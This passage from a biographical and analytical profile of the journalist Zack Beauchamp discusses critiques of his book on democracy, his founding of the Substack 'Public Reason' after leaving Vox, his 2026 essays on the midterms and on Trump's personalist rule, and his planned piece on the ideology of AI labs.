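The deepest disagreement is over what democracy means. The philosopher Oliver Traldi reviewed the book for the Washington Examiner in *This is what democracy looks like* (2025) and denied that equality is the foundation of democracy. He treats democracy as a procedure by which the public decides who should rule. By that standard, the Supreme Court made abortion more subject to democracy when it ended the constitutional right to it in 2022, because voters and legislators could then decide the matter. Trump's plan to strip job protections from tens of thousands of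 civil servants would likewise give elected officials more control over unelected ones.

Six months earlier, a WNYC caller named Lamar had raised a version of this with Beauchamp, asking whether the reactionary spirit would be legitimate if most Americans embraced it. Beauchamp disputed the premise, citing polls that showed broad support for democracy, but said that even a majority could not legitimately abolish it, because without free speech, free association and fair electoral rules, later majorities could not remove the government. He compared such a government to someone who climbs a ladder and then pulls it up.

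This is a good argument for the protections that keep elections fair, and even someone who sees democracy purely as a procedure should accept it. It does not settle Traldi's example of abortion, because voters in a state that bans abortion can still vote their government out. To call the ban undemocratic, Beauchamp would need the stronger claim that democracy requires equality in general, which Traldi rejects. Replacing civil servants is an intermediate case. It may be ordinary accountability when a new government does it, but appointing loyalists to run elections or direct prosecutions could help that government stay in power.

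Voegeli argued that the book is too easy on democracy's supporters, treats its enemies as the only danger, and ignores the shared habits and loyalties on which self-government depends. His main example was Afghanistan, where a 2013 Pew report found that 99 percent of people wanted sharia as the official law. Afghanistan shows that elections alone cannot create a liberal democracy, but it is less relevant to Beauchamp's cases, since Hungary, Israel and India had all held competitive elections for years before their governments began to change the rules.

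Orbán's defeat in the 2026 election bears on both the Hungarian chapter and the book's optimism. The day after the vote, a Carnegie Endowment podcast discussed whether it was a warning to the populists who had imitated him. The 2018 headline said Hungarian democracy had "died," and on WNYC in 2024 Beauchamp called Orbán's state "almost impregnable." He had overstated how secure the system was, although the theory he borrowed from Levitsky and Way allows for an opposition winning on unfair terms. The result also supports him against Phillips-Fein, who had cited Hungary as a reason to doubt his hope that people would tire of reactionary politics.

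### On the Right

Beauchamp's Vox newsletter, On the Right, covered the ideas and trends of the American conservative movement. It was part of a wider effort, which McManus also noticed, by liberal and left-wing writers to study the intellectual roots of the modern right. The UnPopulist's *What Is the Glue Binding the New Right's Disparate Factions?*, a conversation with the political theorist Laura Field, describes the "new right" in its introduction as a loose group of radical intellectuals who are hostile to American liberal democracy and have real influence in Trump's White House. Field thought nationalism and nostalgia for older gender roles helped hold the group together.

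In August 2025 Beauchamp wrote about how the right finds young thinkers in *How conservatives help their young thinkers*. At a conference for liberals where he was moderating a panel on political philosophy, two young attendees had asked him how to get a job in the world of ideas. He admitted in the article that he had no good answer. Internships at liberal magazines and think tanks were competitive and badly paid, and academic jobs were scarce.

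Young conservatives had better options. National Review offered the Buckley and Rhodes fellowships, which paid new graduates to write for a national audience for several years. The Claremont Institute, which publishes the Claremont Review of Books, ran the three-week Publius Fellowship, which provided a $1,500 stipend, $700 for travel, and free housing and meals. Beauchamp knew of no liberal equivalent and thought this gap was helping the right win the future.

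The examples show that conservatives invest in young writers, but Beauchamp qualified his claim that liberals lack such programs with "as far as I can tell." His own career suggests that liberals once had a less formal route, through sites such as the now-defunct ThinkProgress.

Discourse Magazine's *The Death (and Rebirth?) of the Ideas Business* (2025) called Beauchamp's article a "plaintive lament" and used "liberals" to mean anyone opposed to the drift toward authoritarianism. Beauchamp used the word more narrowly in the article, counting libertarians among the young people whom conservative programs already served.

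### The tech right and AI

Beauchamp spoke most clearly about the tech right (technology investors, founders and writers aligned with the American right) in the July 2024 WNYC interview, the day after J.D. Vance accepted the Republican nomination for vice president. Beauchamp said Vance openly acknowledged the influence of Curtis Yarvin, a Silicon Valley blogger who wants to replace democracy with a monarch who would run the country like a CEO.

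Beauchamp connected this to Vance's proposals that Trump fire the civil servants in the executive branch, replace them with "our people" and defy the Supreme Court if it intervened. He called these proposals authoritarian and added that Vance had cited Yarvin in the same interview. The proposals support the charge even without the citation, which shows where some of Vance's thinking came from but not that he shares Yarvin's wish for a monarch.

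It is unclear what position, if any, Beauchamp took on AI politics or AI risk while he was at Vox.

### Fellowships and broadcasts

Perry World House made Beauchamp a Distinguished Visiting Fellow for the 2025–2026 academic year. The Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, has a speaker page for him, apparently from 2025, but it does not identify a debate or which side he took. In September 2025 he returned to WNYC to discuss whether Democrats should force a government shutdown.

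His last known major broadcast as a Vox correspondent was *Far Right Stars Are Bemoaning the Chaos They Created*, an interview for WNYC's On the Media on 24 June, apparently in 2026. He discussed what he called the "hot dog men" of the right, presumably a reference to a television comedy sketch in which a man dressed as a hot dog joins the search for whoever crashed a hot dog-shaped car. His examples were the commentator Ben Shapiro, who was complaining about a podcaster he had made a star; the podcaster Joe Rogan, who was upset about the spread of conspiracy theories; and the activist Christopher Rufo, who was objecting to bigotry in the Republican Party.

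## Leaving Vox and founding Public Reason

Beauchamp left Vox between late June and early November 2026. Neither he nor Vox is known to have given a date. He was still a Vox correspondent in the On the Media interview of 24 June, if that interview dates from 2026, and his first post for Public Reason came out on 4 November, five days before the formal launch.

In a 15 November note accompanying *Public Reason's launch video* (Beauchamp and Yglesias, 2026), Beauchamp mentioned in passing that he had left Vox "to create Public Reason." His biggest worry, he wrote, had been that the idea was "a little too weird." In the launch post, he added that he had covered the same questions at Vox for over a decade and had recently realized there was a better way to answer them.

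In addition to his newsletter work, Beauchamp is head of research and strategic partnerships at the Seneca Society, according to the author note for *Liberalism's Missing Ideology (Neon Liberalism #100, with Zack Beauchamp)*, a podcast he recorded with Hancox-Li (2026). It is unclear when he started there.

### The case for covering ideas

The launch post starts from the reasoning in *The Reactionary Spirit* that because voters rarely reject democracy, would-be authoritarians have to campaign as democrats. To do that they need arguments, which Beauchamp thinks some of them sincerely believe. He concludes that the intellectuals who supply these arguments help cause political change, and that nobody can understand the crisis of democracy without reading them.

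In the rest of his case, Beauchamp criticizes his own side. He says liberals misread Trump's supporters, were unprepared for the postliberal right, and failed to train young people to argue about ideas. For each charge he links to one of his own Vox articles, from 2023, 2019 and 2025, so the new publication grew out of criticisms he had been making for years. He also quotes Laura Field's joke that liberals put ideas last, after pollsters have tested them and before a celebrity rehearses them.

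The argument has a gap, because an authoritarian may need a democratic cover story, but a crude one might do, and then the intellectuals would hardly matter. Beauchamp also needs to show that ideas affect what governments do with power. He offered some evidence three days later in an essay on liberal intellectuals. He wrote that Trump may not be much of an ideologue, but several of his top staff used his victories to carry out ideas that the right had been developing. How much intellectuals matter was also one of the main subjects of his launch conversation with Yglesias.

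Beauchamp thinks coverage of political ideas usually either simplifies them until they are wrong or makes them so esoteric that they seem irrelevant. He covers the state of democracy in America and elsewhere, left-wing and right-wing critiques of liberalism, the liberal international order, and disputes over basic political values. He leaves detailed policy analysis and election handicapping mostly to other outlets.

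### Rawls and the name

The name Public Reason comes from John Rawls, whom Beauchamp calls the greatest political philosopher of the twentieth century. In Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum explains that most people agree governments shouldn't censor political debate without very good reasons, but agree much less about what kinds of reasons citizens ought to offer each other. Some would keep religious reasons out of public debate, some would exclude statements that degrade people for their race or religion, and others would let every viewpoint compete.

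Rawls's answer, at its strictest, is that citizens must justify their fundamental laws by values that everyone could reasonably be expected to endorse. A majority that wants to write its church's teaching on marriage into the constitution can't simply cite scripture, because citizens of other faiths, or of none, have no reason to accept scripture as an authority. The majority has a moral duty, though not a legal one, to argue from shared values such as liberty and equality, and to give up the proposal if it can't.

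Beauchamp concedes that Rawls designed this scheme for an idealized society, but he keeps its ambition that citizens owe each other reasons and should argue as equals. In practice, he promises to defend his own beliefs "without compromise or hesitation" while looking for what is reasonable in the beliefs of people he deeply disagrees with. This standard is much looser than Rawls's test, which can rule arguments out, because it only requires Beauchamp to consider arguments fairly. He doesn't expect this to end in agreement, and he includes in his mission statement Rawls's remark that public reason seldom produces a general agreement of views.

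Beauchamp's promise to treat opponents as equal participants in a shared political project is hard to keep because some of the people he covers, such as the monarchist blogger Curtis Yarvin, reject that project. He can describe Yarvin's case accurately and answer it, but he can't reasonably treat Yarvin as a partner in governing a democracy.

### Money and readers

In the 15 November note, Beauchamp wrote that everything on the site would be free for a month "at least," so the paywall should not start before about 9 December. After the free period, about half of the posts will go only to paying subscribers, who will also get the comment section and the full archive. Members of the most expensive tier, the "Most Reasonable," can join a monthly chat with Beauchamp.

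He promoted the launch with live conversations. Besides Yglesias, his guests were public administration scholar Don Moynihan, journalists Jerusalem Demsas and Asawin Suebsaeng, and Charlie Sykes, a conservative commentator who opposes Trump. He asked readers whether they wanted recordings of the other conversations and said he might make them a regular feature.

Most of what is known about the early audience comes from Beauchamp himself. On 15 November he reported that Public Reason had spent its whole first week on Substack's leaderboard of rising publications, peaking at number 16 in US politics, and was "very close" to the platform's bestseller status, which depends on paid subscriptions. He gave no subscriber count. Around 19 November, Substack's label on his home page read "Over 1,000 subscribers", a figure that doesn't separate paid subscribers from free ones.

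### The midterms and the threat to democracy

Beauchamp published his first post the morning after the midterms. In *Trump’s authoritarianism caused the Democratic tsunami*, Beauchamp (2026) argued that Trump had spent two years trying to govern like a strongman without a strongman's power.

Political scientists call the system he had in mind personalism. One individual holds power, rather than a party or a junta, and subordinates who object too strongly risk their positions. Beauchamp's examples are Vladimir Putin's Russia and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Turkey. He repeats a story from the Atlantic reporter Ashley Parker about a Trump aide who described an unofficial rule that staff carry out an order once the president has given it twice. Personalist rulers tend to make bad policy because nobody corrects them. Beauchamp counts Trump's trade war with Canada and his tariffs on Antarctic islands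 inhabited mainly by penguins as examples. The most damaging case was the war in Iran, which dragged on and pushed up prices.

A real dictator could then have rigged the election. According to Beauchamp, Trump tried several times to tilt it, but courts, states and activists stopped him. Beauchamp concluded that American democracy was more resilient than most people thought. He also warned that a "caged authoritarian" would probably try to break out.

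The headline overstates the argument. By Beauchamp's own account, voters were angry mainly about the cost of living, so authoritarianism caused the defeat only indirectly, through decisions that raised prices. Presidents who tolerate dissent also start unpopular wars. George W. Bush did not run a personalist government, yet his party lost both houses of Congress in 2006, largely because of Iraq. The theory better explains why Republican candidates couldn't save themselves by running against Trump, since he had already purged the people who might have tried.

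A month later, in *Americans Rejected Authoritarianism, Democrats Should Govern Like It*, the political scientist Enos (2026) took the more literal position that voters had rejected authoritarianism itself, and that gas prices did not explain the result. He was not replying to Beauchamp. He put the Democrats' margin at more than 14 points, the largest since the Watergate election of 1974, and noted that Kansas had elected its first Democratic senator in 94 years. Those results show the size of the rebuke but not its cause, since voters furious about gas prices would have cast the same ballot as those furious about the courts.

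By December Beauchamp was more worried about complacency. In *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, Beauchamp (2026) recalled that since early 2025 he had been telling other observers of democracy that things were better than they believed. Now he was arguing with people who thought the danger had passed or had never existed. His main opponent was the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen, who had written that those predicting the end of American democracy "now look foolish." In a 2018 article Cowen had argued that the federal government was too large and unwieldy for fascists to control.

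Beauchamp went through Cowen's list of things that no fascist could control. On the bureaucracy, he pointed to meritless Justice Department cases against Trump's enemies and the departure of nearly 20 percent of the federal workforce in 18 months. He said Congress had failed to defend its power over spending. The Republican majority had blocked efforts to save USAID, the foreign aid agency, and the White House had twice used "pocket rescissions" to withhold money Congress had ordered it to spend. He rated the Supreme Court somewhat better. It had ruled against Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship and a plan to disrupt mail voting, but it had allowed mass layoffs and weakened the Voting Rights Act.

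This is convincing against the claim that a president cannot bend the bureaucracy. It is less decisive on the courts, because the mail voting ruling is an example of the independence Cowen was counting on. Both men had predicted that democracy would survive, but they disagree about how close it came to failing. The election can't settle that question, because a free vote would have followed either a weak threat or a serious one that people worked hard to stop. Beauchamp's practical point doesn't depend on the answer. He expects Trump to pose a different kind of threat in 2027, and people who think the last one was imaginary are unlikely to prepare for it.

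### The Republican response

The day after the launch, Beauchamp (2026) wrote in *The Trump dodge* about how Trump's supporters were explaining their defeat. He borrowed from a 2005 article by Yglesias and Sam Rosenfeld, which used the phrase "incompetence dodge" for liberals who blamed the failure in Iraq on the Bush administration's execution of the war, and so never had to ask whether supporting it had been a mistake.

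He saw the same move after the midterms. Vice President Vance blamed the Iran war, which he said had left Trump's voters feeling betrayed. The commentator Matt Walsh said Trump had abandoned the America First message. The conservative writer Christopher Caldwell gave the most developed version in The New York Times, arguing that Trump had been in a good position a year earlier, with a still-popular agenda, and had then thrown it away.

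Beauchamp's best evidence against this is the timing. Caldwell cited "a few polls" that put Trump's approval near 50 percent, but polling averages from the same period already had his net approval at minus ten or worse. The first big rise in disapproval came in April 2025, just after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. Economic nationalism was central to the America First program, so the public began to turn against Trump while he was carrying that program out.

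The polls don't rule out the Iran war as a culprit, though, and Beauchamp had called it the biggest one on 4 November. That earlier post could also look like a dodge, because it blamed the way Trump governed. Beauchamp avoids the contradiction by denying that Trumpism was ever a set of principles that Trump could betray. In his view, conservative intellectuals are trying to rescue an idea that never existed apart from Trump. He also wrote that Caldwell's use of the polls was so misleading that he had to assume it was deliberate. That is in some tension with the fairness he had promised readers the day before, although he quoted Caldwell at length and called the article the clearest statement of its position. None of the three men is known to have replied.

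### Why liberalism got boring

Beauchamp (2026) makes the fullest case for his publication in *How liberalism got so boring*. He divides political thinking into three levels. The bottom level is policy and strategy, such as how to design a health care system or win a Senate seat. The top level is philosophy, which covers questions such as what freedom means or what makes authority legitimate. Ideology connects the two by guiding how people who hold certain values approach practical questions. He thinks liberals are good at policy and philosophy but have neglected ideology.

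Beauchamp's model is fusionism, the mix of free markets, social conservatism and anti-communism that Ronald Reagan adapted. Fusionists held that if you valued freedom and social stability, you should be suspicious of rules on business and of changes to marriage, but fusionism didn't cover details such as how to structure childcare subsidies. Beauchamp considers this "if-then" form the essence of ideology. He admits that ideology can make people rigid, and blames it for the conservative belief that tax cuts shrink the deficit and for Marxist excuses for the Soviet Union.

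Beauchamp draws on the political scientist Sheri Berman to explain why ideology matters now. In her account, ideologies rise when existing ones lose credibility and rivals then compete to replace them. He thinks the 2016 election began this process in America, and that postliberals and socialists had ideas to offer when it did. Liberals had far fewer, which left Democratic politicians to assemble their message from polls and policy proposals.

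The obvious objection to Beauchamp's argument is that Democrats had just won what he called a "generational blowout," and the party with the livelier intellectuals had lost. He answers that it was a negative victory, won because voters disliked Trump, and that Americans remain unhappy with both parties. His claim is therefore about the long run, and one election can't prove or refute it. His examples of Reagan and European social democracy show that ideologies can help build lasting movements, but not that a party's intellectuals can produce an ideology whenever the party needs one.

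On 22 November, Hancox-Li, the executive editor of Liberal Currents, discussed the essay with Beauchamp on the magazine's podcast. They talked about how liberalism became boring and what it would mean to treat it as a way of life. The episode's summary adopts his diagnosis, stating that liberalism needs "big ideas to fill the gap between philosophy and politics."

### Plans for Musk and the AI labs

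In the launch post, Beauchamp listed seven pieces for the early days of Public Reason. Three, on the midterms, the Republican debate and liberal intellectuals, were out by 12 November. Two others concern technology, and neither appears to have come out by early December. One would examine the ideological influences on Elon Musk and how they shaped his alignment with Trump and the Republican Party. So far Musk is mentioned only in passing, in the essay on liberalism, where Beauchamp names him and the Trump advisers Stephen Miller and Russ Vought as people who used Trump's victories to put the right's new ideas into effect.

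The other would look at the ideology of the leading AI labs and how they are "encoding their beliefs into products that are shaping our future." Beauchamp assumes that the labs have an ideology and that it affects what they build. He hasn't yet said which beliefs he means or whether he objects to them, and he doesn't say in the description how dangerous he thinks AI might be.
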